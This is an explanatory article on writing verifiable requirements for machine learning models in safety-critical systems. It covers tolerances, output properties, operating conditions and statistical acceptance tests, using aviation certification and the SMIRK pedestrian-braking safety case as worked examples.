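# How to write verifiable requirements for a machine learning model: tolerances, output properties and responses to adversarial inputs

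## What a requirement on a learned model is, and how it differs from one on ordinary software

A requirement is a statement of what a system or component must do, written so that someone can check whether it does. Engineers write requirements before they build a product, agree on them with the customer (and, in regulated industries, with an authority), and test the finished product against them. A learned model is a function from inputs to outputs. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the function's parameters by adjusting them until it reproduces a set of examples well enough. The object detectors in driver-assistance systems and the language models behind chat assistants are learned models.

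An engineer writing a requirement for a sorting routine doesn't need to state how many lists it may sort wrongly, because everyone understands the number to be zero. Every model that finds pedestrians in camera images misses some, so the engineer has to state how many misses are acceptable and in which images. The engineer also has to specify what form each output must take, and what should happen when an image is unlike anything in the training data or when someone has tampered with the scene.

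A verifiable requirement names the inputs it applies to and sets a measurable condition on the outputs. It also needs an acceptance test, which is a procedure and a decision rule, fixed in advance, for determining whether the requirement is met. "The detector shall be accurate and robust" is not verifiable, because two people could test the same detector in different ways and reach opposite verdicts that both fit the wording. If a requirement permits some departure from the ideal result, that tolerance needs a number, a unit and a population of inputs. "5% errors" is incomplete because it doesn't specify the population, and 5% of all frames from a Californian summer is a very different tolerance from 5% of frames at dusk in rain.

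### Tracing a requirement to code and test

Civil aviation has one of the strictest versions of this practice. Its guidance for airborne software is DO-178C, which both the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency accept. Before any code exists, engineers list the aircraft's functions, consider what would happen if each one failed, and assign each an assurance level from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). They then break the requirements down to the level of individual pieces of software. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) explain in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* that the developer must trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the test cases that check those lines, and the test results. The links must work in both directions so that an auditor can find any requirement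 that nobody implemented and any code that serves no requirement.

An invented requirement on ordinary software might read, "When radio height is below 500 feet and the landing gear is not locked down, the software shall set GEAR WARNING to true within 200 milliseconds." A programmer turns this into one comparison and one logical test. A tester who has never seen the code can work out the test cases, and the expected result of each, from the wording. The cases are 499 feet and 500 feet, with the gear locked and unlocked and a timer on the output.

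The tester then measures structural coverage, the share of the code's statements and decisions that the tests have run. If a branch never ran, either a test is missing or the branch implements no requirement. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition within a decision can change its outcome by itself.

### Where a learned model breaks the chain

Now replace the comparison with a neural network that finds the runway in images from a camera in the aircraft's nose.

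In *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities*, Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues (2022) write that a component's design should ideally rest on a clear input domain and a clear relation from input to output. A learned model's surroundings are often too varied to reduce to a clear domain, and the relation is given by examples, such as thousands of images on which someone has marked the runway. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, make the same point in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*: the intended behaviour emerges from training, without the "shall" statements from which certification normally starts. Because no written requirement gives the right answer for a particular image, someone has to mark the runway in every test image as well.

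Tracing also fails, for three reasons given by Durand and colleagues. First, a model often has millions of parameters, and different inputs involve different subsets of them, so nobody can isolate one parameter's effect on the output. Second, training sets the parameter values from data, whereas the constants of a yaw controller derive from physics or from a requirement. To justify a parameter value, an engineer would have to trace the training data to the requirements. Third, some models build intermediate representations of the input that people cannot interpret.

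A learned model will make errors even when everybody has done the job properly. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) separates three sources of error. The chosen type of model can represent only certain functions, and the closest of these to the ideal function *f*, called *h\**, may still differ from *f* (approximation error). The training data are a finite sample, so the function that fits them best may differ from *h\** (estimation error). The training algorithm may also stop short of that best-fitting function (optimisation error). More data reduces the estimation error but not the approximation error.

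Salay and Czarnecki (2018) acknowledge in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that programmed software also has an error rate, because it has bugs. But a programmer who finds a bug can correct the line responsible. If a model misses a runway, its developer can add images and retrain it, but the new model may miss a different runway. Once training has ended and the parameters are frozen, an ordinary network of this kind always gives the same output for the same image. The uncertainty is about which images will arrive in service and what the model will do with those that nobody tested.

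Structural coverage is meaningless for a neural network, because the figure would be the same for a model that finds every runway as for one that finds none. The code is largely loops that multiply and add, and one image runs practically all of it and uses every weight. A single test case can therefore produce 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out.

Salay and Czarnecki went through the 83 software methods in ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, and estimated what share of the verification and testing methods would still apply to machine learning, counting each highly recommended method double. With no specification but an implementation that people can interpret, the share was 50% for verification and 52% for testing. With a specification but an implementation that nobody can interpret, it was 26% for verification and 97% for testing. These figures depend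 on their own judgement of each method and on the standard as it stood at the time. They suggest that someone who cannot look inside a model can still test it almost as they would ordinary software, provided there is a requirement to test against.

Learned models often have no requirements. In *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019) reviewed the engineering of learned models, using automated driving as their example, and found that the models lack requirements specifications, design specifications, interpretability and robustness. When they compared learned models with SQuaRE, a family of standards for system and software quality, the missing requirements and weak robustness were the most serious of these problems. Part of the cause is that teams habitually collect one body of data and split it into training and test sets. Both sets are then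 missing whatever the collection left out, and nobody knows how either relates to the data the model will receive in operation.

### What a model requirement has to contain

Mattioli and colleagues offer a list of what should go into the missing document. Their paper came out of the first year of Confiance.ai, a French programme in which companies and research centres develop methods for trustworthy learned components in critical systems. Its main entries are these:

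- **Performance objectives**, in quantitative terms and with tolerances where applicable. For the runway detector, this means how far a marked corner may lie from the true one, and in what share of which images.
- **Output properties**, such as boundaries and normalisation. An output property is a condition that outputs must satisfy whatever the correct answer is: a runway corner must lie inside the image, or class scores must sum to one (normalisation is rescaling to a fixed scale of this kind). A monitor can check such a condition in flight, without knowing where the runway is.
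- **The expected response to robustness or generalisation problems**. The paper's example is adversarial attacks, in which someone chooses or alters an input to make the model fail. Inputs unlike the training data, which may arise with no attacker at all, belong here too.
- **Derived requirements**, each with the reason for its existence. These come out of design decisions and have no direct parent in the customer's requirements. If the designers shrink every image to save computing time, a distant runway may cover only a few pixels, and a new minimum size follows. The engineers responsible for system safety have to see such a requirement, because nobody upstream has considered it.
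- **Consistency with the data requirements**. Model requirements, data requirements or both together must cover every requirement that the larger system places on the learned component, and they must not contradict each other. A model requirement that includes night approaches conflicts with a data requirement that asks only for daylight images.

The list is useful as a set of headings, but it contains no sample requirement and no figures. Under it, data requirements must be verifiable, but the model's own clauses need no acceptance test. It also classes performance objectives as "non-functional" requirements, which is odd for a detector, since detecting is its function. Vogelsang and Borg (2019), in *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, drew the opposite conclusion from interviews with only four data scientists. They found that requirements engineers have to understand performance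 measures in order to write good functional requirements. The classification matters in practice because a team that treats the error rate as a secondary quality may not settle it until after the model exists.

American regulators have moved towards a similar list. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has told industry in meetings that applicants will have to base requirements on certain characteristics of a trained model. These include its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, the sensitivity of its output to a change in the input, and its behaviour inside and outside its operational design domain (the stated conditions under which the system has to work). The applicant must then show that the deployed system meets those requirements. The FAA emphasises evidence about the finished model, and it has criticised ED-324/ARP6983, an aviation standard still in draft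 when Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote, for focusing too much on the development process.

### Two requirements compared

The table sets the gear warning beside a requirement for the runway detector. All the figures are invented.

| Clause | Gear warning (programmed) | Runway detector (learned) |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Radio height below 500 feet, landing gear not locked down | Nose-camera images from daylight approaches to paved runways, 0.5 to 3 km from the threshold, visibility at least 5 km |
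| Required result | GEAR WARNING is true within 200 ms | All four runway corners lie within 10 pixels of their surveyed positions |
| Tolerance | None stated; everyone understands zero | At most 1% of images in that population may fail |
| Output property | True or false, fixed by the variable's type | Four points inside the image and a confidence between 0 and 1, for every input |
| Adversarial input | No clause | An attacker without access to the model may lay one printed panel of up to 4 square metres beside the runway; of 100 panel designs, at most 5 may cause a failure |
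| Unfamiliar input | Covered by the input condition | Outside the stated conditions, the system withholds the output and shows "no runway data" within 200 ms |
| Acceptance test | Boundary cases; reject on any failure | 299 images, each drawn at random from a different approach; reject on any failure |
| Trace | To lines of code and test cases | To the data requirements, the test set and the test results |

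Whether the gear warning applies depends on two measured quantities, and the software has both. The detector's input clause describes the scene, but the model receives pixels. Someone therefore has to record the distance and visibility for every test image to establish which images the requirement covers. In flight, the system needs another way to recognise when the conditions no longer hold.

Because its requirement includes a tolerance, a detector may fail on an image and still meet the requirement, whereas one wrong answer refutes the claim that the gear warning works. The detector's acceptance test therefore has to draw a conclusion about a whole population from a sample. The test uses 299 images because a model that is right in exactly 99% of images has a chance of 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5%, of getting through them without a failure, and a worse model has a smaller chance. Each image comes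 from a different approach because successive frames of one approach are nearly identical.

For the output property, a compiler enforces the type of GEAR WARNING, but the last layer of a network can produce any number unless its designer constrains it, so it could place a corner at pixel −40. As for the adversarial clause, forging a height of 600 feet would silence the gear warning, but the software would still have responded correctly to the value it received. Defending the sensor is a separate job. With the printed panel, the model gives a wrong answer even though the image is a true picture of the runway with a panel beside it and the right answer has not changed.

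### Is the training data the specification?

Some engineers doubt that anyone can write requirements of this sort for the tasks people use learning for. They argue that engineers turn to learning when they cannot write the rule down. For example, nobody has a definition of a pedestrian that a program could apply to pixels, and if someone did, there would be no need to train a model. In their view, the examples are therefore the specification, and the only thing left to check is whether the model fits them.

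Delseny and colleagues use the word "pedestrian" to show the limits of definitions. A dictionary defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which leaves out wheelchair users. Using "person" instead doesn't solve the problem, because the dictionary defines that as "human", which is no clearer. They conclude that data may in some cases be the only way to specify the intended function, and that the dataset must count as part of the specification. Mattioli and colleagues partly agree, allowing that training data could count as detailed requirements.

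Engineers sometimes already have a rule and use learning to save computing power. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a Collins Aerospace tool that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, using a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. The engineers can obtain a reference answer for any input by running the algorithm. The FAA and Collins agreed on how to show compliance for this network at level D, where the stakes are low.

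Salay and Czarnecki write that "a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification". A specification covers a potentially infinite set of cases, while a training set covers a finite one and may contain few dangerous cases because they are rare in real life. Many different models can also fit the same examples but disagree on other inputs, and the examples give no way to choose between them.

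*Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) describes a case from the Covid-19 pandemic that is even harder to reconcile with the argument that the training data are the specification. Developers who wanted to detect the disease in chest scans used a dataset of children's scans as the comparison group, and their models learned to distinguish adults from children. If the training data were the specification, those models met it. Yet nobody would call them Covid-19 detectors, so the developers must have had a requirement in mind that was not in the data.

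A dataset that serves as a specification has to be correct, complete and representative, as Delseny and colleagues require, so a defender of this approach can answer that the data were bad. But someone must first state the conditions of use that the data should represent. Kuwajima and colleagues, who want test data to serve as the requirements specification and training data as the design specification, do this explicitly. Their example assigns 40% of the test data to fine days, 30% to fine nights, 20% to rainy days and 10% to rainy nights. The model must recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles by day, and 85% of both by night. The team then collects images to match this specification, which people have already written in words and numbers.

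Seshia (2021), in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, avoids the same problem of how to specify "a car" by specifying the whole system first. For automatic emergency braking, the property is G(dist(vehicle, object) > Δ), where G means "at all times", so the vehicle must always stay more than a distance Δ from any object. The formula includes none of the neural network's inputs or outputs. It also allows the network's errors to be sorted by consequence. In the braking example, some misclassifications were of no concern, while another was a real hazard.

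Requirements can also specify partial properties of the model itself. Seshia's list includes robustness, monotonicity (the output never falls when a given input rises) and invariance to geometric changes in the image. Giunchiglia and colleagues add rules that people know before they collect any data. For example, a traffic light cannot be red and green at once, and a patient's ten-year risk of a disease cannot be lower than the five-year risk. Such rules are worth writing down because models with good accuracy scores break them.

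Salay and Czarnecki define a specification as a precondition and a postcondition. For every input *I* that satisfies the precondition, the pair (*I*, *F*(*I*)) must satisfy the postcondition. A specification is complete if it allows exactly one output for each legal input, and partial if it allows at least one and possibly many. An invariant adds the requirement that *F*(*g*(*I*)) = *F*(*I*) for some change *g*, such as moving the picture one pixel to the right. They also show that a stronger requirement can be easier to write. For example, "detect every obstacle" is stronger than "detect every pedestrian", but it doesn't require a definition of a pedestrian. It is enough for a system that only has to avoid collisions, but not for a car that must hit one of two obstacles and has to know which of them is a person.

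Partial properties rule out certain failures, but a useless model can still satisfy them. A detector that always answers "no pedestrian" is invariant. A traffic-light model that never reports any colour never reports two at once, and a risk model that gives every patient 10% at every horizon never predicts a lower risk over a longer period. So partial properties also need a performance clause, and measuring performance takes examples with known answers. Seshia's braking property has a different weakness, because it depends on the brakes, the road and the other drivers as well as the network. Someone still has to work out how good the network must be.

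Salay and Czarnecki name a further difficulty, the grounding problem. They propose that anything with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected and standing, is very likely a pedestrian. Checking this against an image requires definitions of "leg" and "torso", which are no easier to write than a definition of "pedestrian". Later work has not removed the problem. In *RBT4DNN* (2025), a method for testing neural networks against requirements, developers write preconditions from a glossary of visible features. One example requires the model to label a handwritten digit as 2 if it is a 2 and has very low height. The requirement is clear, but checking it still requires a way to determine, independently of the model under test, whether the digit is a 2.

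A tester doesn't need a definition of a pedestrian, however, only a written rule for deciding whether each test image shows one. For example, the rule could count every person outside a vehicle, including wheelchair users, and have two annotators label each image independently, with a third settling disagreements. Some cases will still be doubtful, and the requirement can state how to score them. Testers can then check the performance clause by measuring the model against the labelled dataset, while the partial properties cover inputs that no test set contains.

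Giunchiglia and colleagues concede that nobody should expect to know every requirement at the start. In their proposed development process, a team that finds something unexpected at any stage goes back to check the requirements first and then the data. This is sensible, provided that a team that changes a clause after seeing the test results then uses fresh test data, which their process does not specify. Otherwise, the team has fitted the requirement to the model.

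## Deriving the requirements from hazards and operating conditions

The numbers in a requirement on a machine learning model should follow from the harm that the model's errors could cause. Safety engineers begin with a hazard, a situation that could lead to harm, such as a car failing to brake for a pedestrian. They then write a safety requirement for the whole system and decide how much of it each component must meet. The model's share becomes a measurable target for inputs from stated operating conditions.

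*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, describes this process for learned models. The first two of its six stages deal with requirements. In stage 1, engineers allocate safety requirements to the component in words that would apply equally to one written by a programmer. For example, when a car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component must identify the pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions. In stage 2, they turn those words into measurable targets for the model. The acceptable level of risk has to come from the safety assessment of the whole system, which can draw on the performance of an existing system, a standard, or the judgement of experts and users.

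The model may need to achieve less if another component does part of the job or a person supervises, because either could catch the model's errors. Hawkins and colleagues add that engineers who rely on a person must allow for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it.

As an example with invented figures, suppose a car manufacturer accepts one needless emergency braking, such as for a traffic cone, per 10,000 hours of driving. If the radar detects something other than a pedestrian on a collision course once every 10 hours, there are 1,000 such encounters in that time, so at most 1 in 1,000 may end in braking. If a separate rule-based check stops nine out of ten false detections, the camera model may wrongly report a pedestrian in 1 encounter out of 100. An encounter that lasts 4 seconds at 10 images a second produces 40 images. If errors in successive images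 were independent, the limit per image would be 1 − 0.99^(1/40), or about 0.025%. In practice the errors are seldom independent, so a limit per encounter is safer than a limit per image.

### SMIRK's hazards and targets

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency brake called SMIRK and presents the complete safety case. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator. A radar reports an object ahead, and software calculates the time to collision. If that time is less than 4 seconds, a neural network (YOLOv5s, a small object detector) looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. When it finds one, a "safety cage" checks that the image resembles the training data and that the detection is physically plausible. If both checks pass, the car brakes at full power.

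The system safety requirement is for SMIRK to brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. In a hazard workshop, the project team identified one hazard for each way of violating this requirement. The first is missing a pedestrian, which is very severe, although the driver can still brake. The second is braking when no collision is imminent ("ghost braking"), which can also kill and which the driver has no chance to counteract. The team allocated both hazards to the pedestrian recognition component, which consists of the detector and the safety cage.

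For the detailed targets, the team adapted many requirements from Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*. Engineers who had not developed the model then tested it on 208,884 simulated images. The images showed three human figures that were not in the training data (a woman in business clothes, a child and a male road worker), as well as cubes and pyramids.

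| Target, when the radar gives less than 4 s to collision | Origin of the figure | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of 93% within 80 m | An example in AMLAS | 96.1%; with safety cage 94.4% |
| False negative rate of at most 7% within 50 m | Inspired by a 2019 paper by Henriksson and others | 0.18%; with safety cage 3.2% |
| False positives per image of at most 0.1% within 80 m | The same 2019 paper | 0.21%; with safety cage 0.015% |
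| No pedestrian within 80 m missed in more than one of five consecutive images, in 99% of sequences | One in five from Gauerhof and colleagues | 99.87% of sequences; with safety cage 97.7% |
| Position within 50 cm of the true one, within 80 m | Gauerhof and colleagues | Largest error 12.8 cm |
| At least 10 images a second | Effect of delay on braking distance | Slowest image 52 ms |

### Where the figures came from

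Only the last target in the table has a reason specific to SMIRK. With 10 images a second, the car travels about 2 metres between images at its top speed of 70 km/h, and Borg and colleagues judged that reacting faster would hardly shorten the total braking distance.

The 4-second trigger came from the design of an earlier braking system, and the team checked it against braking distances at different speeds. The trigger probably also explains the 80-metre limit, since a car at 70 km/h covers 78 metres in 4 seconds. But SMIRK's operating conditions also include people running towards the car at almost 15 km/h, who can be up to 94 metres away four seconds before a collision. The general requirement to identify pedestrians covers a runner at that distance, but the detection targets don't. Beyond 80 metres, the component missed the child in 24% of images.

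Gauerhof and colleagues based their 50 metres on stopping distance. They assumed that a car braking comfortably on a damp road loses about 20 km/h per second, and concluded that it needs around 50 metres to stop from 60 km/h. It would actually stop in 25 metres, because it takes 3 seconds at an average of 30 km/h. Fifty metres is how far it would go in 3 seconds without slowing down. The error does no harm, because it makes the requirement stricter. For SMIRK at 70 km/h, the same braking takes 34 metres, which leaves 16 metres, or 0.8 seconds, between the 50-metre mark and the point where the car has to start braking. An engineer deriving a target from the hazard would therefore ask how often the detector misses the same pedestrian in all eight images taken in that time, but SMIRK has no target for this.

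The original justification for the one-in-five limit does not hold for SMIRK. Gauerhof and colleagues had a camera that delivered 30 images a second and a downstream component that ignored changes lasting a single image. SMIRK processes 10 images a second, so each missed image covers three times as much time. Gauerhof and colleagues judged 50 centimetres to be a sufficient safety margin but gave no calculation.

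In AMLAS, the 93% only illustrates what a performance requirement looks like and isn't derived from a hazard. Borg and colleagues write that they validated it empirically, in a feasibility analysis and later in system tests. A feasibility analysis can show that a detector can reach 93%. The system tests were simulated drives, and in all 25 drives with a pedestrian, SMIRK recognised the person in the first possible image. These results are evidence about a detector much better than 93%, so they don't show that one at 93% would be safe. SMIRK avoided a collision in 23 of the 25 drives. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car, so a better detector would not have helped.

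The 0.1% limit is rightly stricter than the 7% limit, because it guards against the hazard that the driver cannot control. If a later version of SMIRK no longer relied on an attentive driver, the argument for tolerating 7% would no longer hold. The 0.1% limit also uses the wrong denominator. Ghost braking can happen only when no pedestrian is there, but the testers divided the false positives by all images, and 96% of those within 80 metres showed a pedestrian. The limit would have allowed 158 false positives in that set. If all of them had fallen on the 5,880 images without a pedestrian, the error rate on those images would have been 2.7%. The actual result with the safety cage was much better. The component rejected every cube and pyramid, and SMIRK never braked for one in the simulated drives.

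Borg and colleagues borrowed the figures so that other researchers could compare SMIRK with earlier work. That reason would not justify a manufacturer using the same figures for a real car.

### Passing the tests without meeting the requirements

The independent testers concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements. Their own results leave room for doubt.

They calculated "accuracy" as the number of correctly detected pedestrians divided by the total number of images, including those with nobody in them. A perfect detector would have scored 96.3% on this set. If 10% of the images had been empty, it would have scored 90% and failed. For the sequence target, they accepted two or more misses in up to 3% of sequences, although the requirement allows only 1%. The result with the safety cage was 2.3%, so it passed the test despite exceeding the requirement's limit.

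The robustness requirements are harder to verify because they contain no figures for the model's performance. For pedestrians within 50 metres, the component must "perform as required" in every situation within the operating conditions and identify them irrespective of their upright pose, size and appearance. When the testers examined subsets of the images, the detector missed 16% of pedestrians who were partly outside the picture, and 22% with the safety cage. SMIRK failed if "as required" means at most 7% misses in every situation, but it passed if the limit applies to all images together, because only 1,031 of them showed pedestrians partly outside the picture.

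Appearance also made a difference. With the safety cage on, the component missed the male road worker in 2,600 images and the woman in 87, out of about 67,600 each. Without the cage, it missed the man in 54 images and the woman in 74. This may be because the cage rejects images unlike the training data, and none of the three figures used for training wore work clothes. It is impossible to say whether a thirtyfold difference violates "irrespective of their appearance", since the overall miss rate for the road worker was still below 4%.

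SMIRK has no requirement about attacks. The team gave security low priority because it followed ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when a vehicle function works as designed but not well enough, and excludes deliberate attacks. AMLAS would have given the team a reason to include them, because it counts a security requirement as a safety requirement if it influences how safety-critical the model's output is. For example, a pattern printed on a jacket that hid its wearer from the detector would cause the missed-pedestrian hazard from the workshop.

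### Stating operating conditions in terms of the image

All these targets apply only within the operational design domain. Borg and colleagues kept SMIRK's domain small so that they could finish a complete safety case. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on single-lane asphalt roads in open country, in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic, at most one pedestrian, and no dirt on the sensors. Rain, dusk and a smeared lens are outside the domain, so the 93% figure does not cover them.

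*Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues, 2024) sets operating conditions for a camera system that looks for intruding drones, and a second set, in terms of the image, for the system's model. The system's conditions include drones between 0.5 and 1 metre in size, in town or country, between 6 am and 10 pm. The model's conditions cover the drone's size and position in the image, the image's mean brightness and the coarseness of the background. The accuracy target is 90% in the two nearer distance zones and 80% in the farthest, because a close intruder leaves less time to react.

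Conditions in this form can expose faults in a dataset. Drones were supposed to appear anywhere in the image with equal probability, but in the original data 70% of them lay in a narrow area at the centre. The developers cropped and recombined images until the positions were evenly distributed. The size condition and the developers' check of it may use different units. The condition sets an upper limit of 100 px² for 95% of the drones, and the developers considered the data compliant because almost 95% of the boxes were smaller than 100 × 100 pixels. If px² means area, as it normally does, the second limit is 100 times the first.

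Some conditions are easier to enforce outside the model. A distant airliner looks much like a drone, so Belcaid and colleagues suggest forbidding installation near airports. The operator can follow that rule without any image processing.

Image terms also help with SMIRK's vague clauses. One of them requires the component to identify pedestrians "irrespective of their size with respect to the camera". SMIRK's camera is 752 pixels wide and covers 45 degrees, so an object 1 metre tall appears about 908/*d* pixels tall at a distance of *d* metres. A person of 1 metre at 50 metres is 18 pixels tall, and a person of 2 metres at 10 metres is 182 pixels tall. The clause could then read:

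> This requirement applies within the operational design domain to upright, fully visible pedestrians who are 1 to 2 m tall and 10 to 50 m from the car. The component shall miss the pedestrian in at most 7% of images in each of three bands of the pedestrian's height in the image: 18 to 39, 40 to 79, and 80 to 182 pixels. An image counts as a miss if no predicted box overlaps the pedestrian. The test set shall contain the same number of separate crossings in each band.

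The bands are invented and the 7% is still borrowed, but two testers would now reach the same verdict on the same images. Requiring the result in every band prevents good results on large, easy pedestrians from offsetting poor results on small ones. The definition of a miss also matters. SMIRK's testers counted a box as a false positive if it overlapped the true one too little, even when it contained part of a real person. Borg and colleagues point out that braking would have been right in those cases. People partly outside the picture need their own clause, with a figure derived from the hazard.

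### Should performance and robustness be separate?

SMIRK follows AMLAS in dividing its requirements into performance and robustness. In AMLAS, performance covers quantities such as classification accuracy. Robustness means performing well on inputs that resemble the training data but differ from them, whether because of the surroundings (a flooded road) or the system (a failing sensor). Hawkins and colleagues suggest looking for robustness requirements by listing how inputs vary. SMIRK's team adopted one of their examples, "irrespective of their pose with respect to the camera", and limited it to upright poses.

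The separation has some merit, because listing variations is a different job from setting error rates and may involve different experts. Hawkins and colleagues also warn against relying on a single measure, because errors differ in their consequences. Reading a 40 mph sign as 70, for example, is worse than reading it as 30. But a robustness clause can't be tested on its own and has to refer back to the performance targets. That reference can be unclear, as it is in SMIRK's "as required".

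Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, argue that each performance requirement should name the conditions under which it must hold, including the state of the camera. Their example takes the AMLAS requirement about pedestrians at 50 metres and adds a reference to one row of a table of conditions. The first row describes a camera with no degradation, and other rows add problems such as a scratched lens or a sensor that has moved out of place.

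To build the table, engineers start from a list of factors that degrade a camera image and sort them into five groups: manufacturing variation, ageing, use, environment, and interaction with the rest of the vehicle. They give each factor two or three states and combine the states within each group, leaving out combinations that cannot occur. The five groups produce 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 rows, respectively.

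This is a position paper without an experiment, and its states are too vague to test because they are labels such as "false" and "true" or "low" and "high", with no physical values. The definition of a lens scratch is circular: a "low" scratch is one the model can tolerate, and a "high" scratch is one that impairs detection. No model can therefore meet a requirement to detect pedestrians normally through a "high" scratch. The paper lists "malicious attacks" as either true or false, with no specific attack for a tester to carry out. The engineers combine states only within a group, so no row covers a scratched lens in poor light. Combining all five groups would give about 80 million rows, and Shahbeigi and colleagues leave choosing the most critical ones to future work.

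The joined form is still better if someone replaces the labels with measurements. A tester can check "at most 7% misses within 50 metres with up to 5% of the lens area covered by mud" by putting mud on a camera lens. The 5% is invented, and in a real project it would need a source, such as a survey of cars in winter or the point at which a cleaning system switches on.

### Taking the limits from human vision

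In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) propose basing such limits on human perception instead. They argue that if a change to an image doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect the model's either.

The measure Δ*v* puts changes as different as frost and blur on a single scale. It is 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture. Otherwise it is 1 − VIF, where VIF (visual information fidelity) is an established estimate of how much picture quality remains compared with the original. Δ*v* takes account of the particular image, which a brightness setting would not. The same increase in brightness that helps a viewer see a dark picture hides things in a pale one.

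About 2,000 people, recruited online, then looked at pictures for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether each one showed a car. The researchers used eight kinds of change, including frost, defocus blur, brightness and noise, selected using a checklist of hazards in computer vision. For each kind, they prepared 1,000 pairs of original and altered images, and five people judged every image. The limit is the value of Δ*v* at which people do significantly worse than on the originals. For photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, the limit was 0.84 for frost, 0.98 for defocus blur and 0.48 for colour jitter.

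The main requirement is that the model must be at least as accurate on images altered up to the limit as it is on the originals. A second requirement compares the model's answers before and after the change, so testers can apply it to unlabelled images.

None of 13 image classifiers of the time met the requirements with 95% confidence, partly because of the test itself. ResNet50 classified 99.53% of original images and 99.08% of noisy ones correctly, and the estimated drop in accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.61 percentage points. To pass, the drop plus 1.645 standard deviations had to be zero or less. With the same standard deviation, ResNet50 would have failed even if it had classified every noisy image correctly, because −0.47 + 1.645 × 0.61 is about +0.5. Some of the other classifiers had real weaknesses. In a test on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures, one lost 8 percentage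 points of accuracy when the contrast changed.

The requirement is also purely relative. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a model passes even though it recognises only one in three original images and one in three altered images, so a safety engineer would have to add an absolute target. The limits don't carry over between kinds of image. For frost, the limit was 0.84 on ImageNet photographs and 0.61 on CIFAR-10. A team with a new camera or task would have to repeat the experiment, and so far the figures cover only the task of deciding whether a picture contains a car.

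A more basic objection is that the method doesn't take the hazard into account. When fog is too thick for people to see a pedestrian, the method sets no requirement for the model, but the pedestrian is still in the road. The system requirement has to cover that case, for example by requiring the car to slow down. Within the limits of human sight, the method does supply the range of conditions missing from SMIRK's "irrespective of" clauses. A clause could allow at most 7% misses within 50 metres in frost up to a stated Δ*v*. The 7% would be derived from the hazard, and the Δ*v* from tests in which people look for pedestrians in pictures from the same camera.

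## Setting a performance tolerance and testing it

SMIRK's limit on missed pedestrians, a false negative rate of at most 7% within 50 metres, leaves the tester to decide what to count, where to get the test cases and how many failures to accept. A complete tolerance clause settles seven things in advance: the metric, the unit counted, the population, the subgroups, the limit, the confidence level and the decision rule. For a pedestrian detector, it could read:

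> This requirement applies to encounters in which an upright pedestrian crosses the road ahead within the operational design domain. An encounter lasts while the pedestrian's distance from the car falls from 50 m to 34 m. The component fails in an encounter if it misses the pedestrian in two or more of any five consecutive images. It shall fail in less than 7% of encounters in each of three groups: children, adults in ordinary clothes, and adults in work clothes. A component that breaks the limit for any group shall have at most a 5% chance of passing the test. After training has ended, the testers shall draw 915 encounters for each group at random from a year of recordings in the intended market. The component passes if it fails in at most 51 encounters in every group.

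The 7% is still SMIRK's borrowed figure, now applied to encounters instead of images, and the other details are invented.

The choice of metric can make a useless model look good. If one part in 200 is defective, a model that calls every part intact is 99.5% accurate but finds no defects. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes how the certification company TÜV AUSTRIA audits learned models. One typical mistake it lists is reporting accuracy without precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of real defects that the model finds).

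The unit matters because a detector that never recognises one person in 20 has the same miss rate per image as a detector that recognises everyone but misses them in one image in 20. The unrecognised people get no protection, whereas a single missed image delays braking by a tenth of a second.

Without a confidence level, testers can't tell whether a good result was luck. In an example from Schweighofer and colleagues, a model must be right in more than 90% of cases, and it scores 94% in testing. With 100 test cases, a model whose true accuracy is exactly 90% would score at least that well 11.7% of the time, so the result doesn't meet the usual 5% standard. With 200 cases, the chance falls to 3.2%, so a score of 94% meets the standard.

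Without a limit, a test can't show whether the model passes, and a team that sets the limit after the test can choose one the model meets. Using a decision rule that differs from the limit has much the same effect, as when SMIRK's testers applied a 3% rule to the 1% limit for sequences.

### A population that testers can sample

Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, criticised the draft EU AI Act for requiring extensive documentation but no testable level of quality. They instead proposed defining the application domain precisely enough for random sampling, deriving minimum performance requirements from the risks, and running a statistical test on independent samples from that domain. They call the resulting quality functional trustworthiness. Schweighofer and colleagues, including all three, made it the core of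 TÜV AUSTRIA's audits.

The domain definition describes a procedure for obtaining one case at a time, because nobody can write down the probability of every image a camera might record. In the audit scheme, it covers the intended use and operating conditions, the technical requirements for the inputs (such as camera settings), and the sampling procedure. Because readers will still interpret the definition slightly differently, Schweighofer and colleagues borrow a standard from product liability law and ask what an average informed user would understand.

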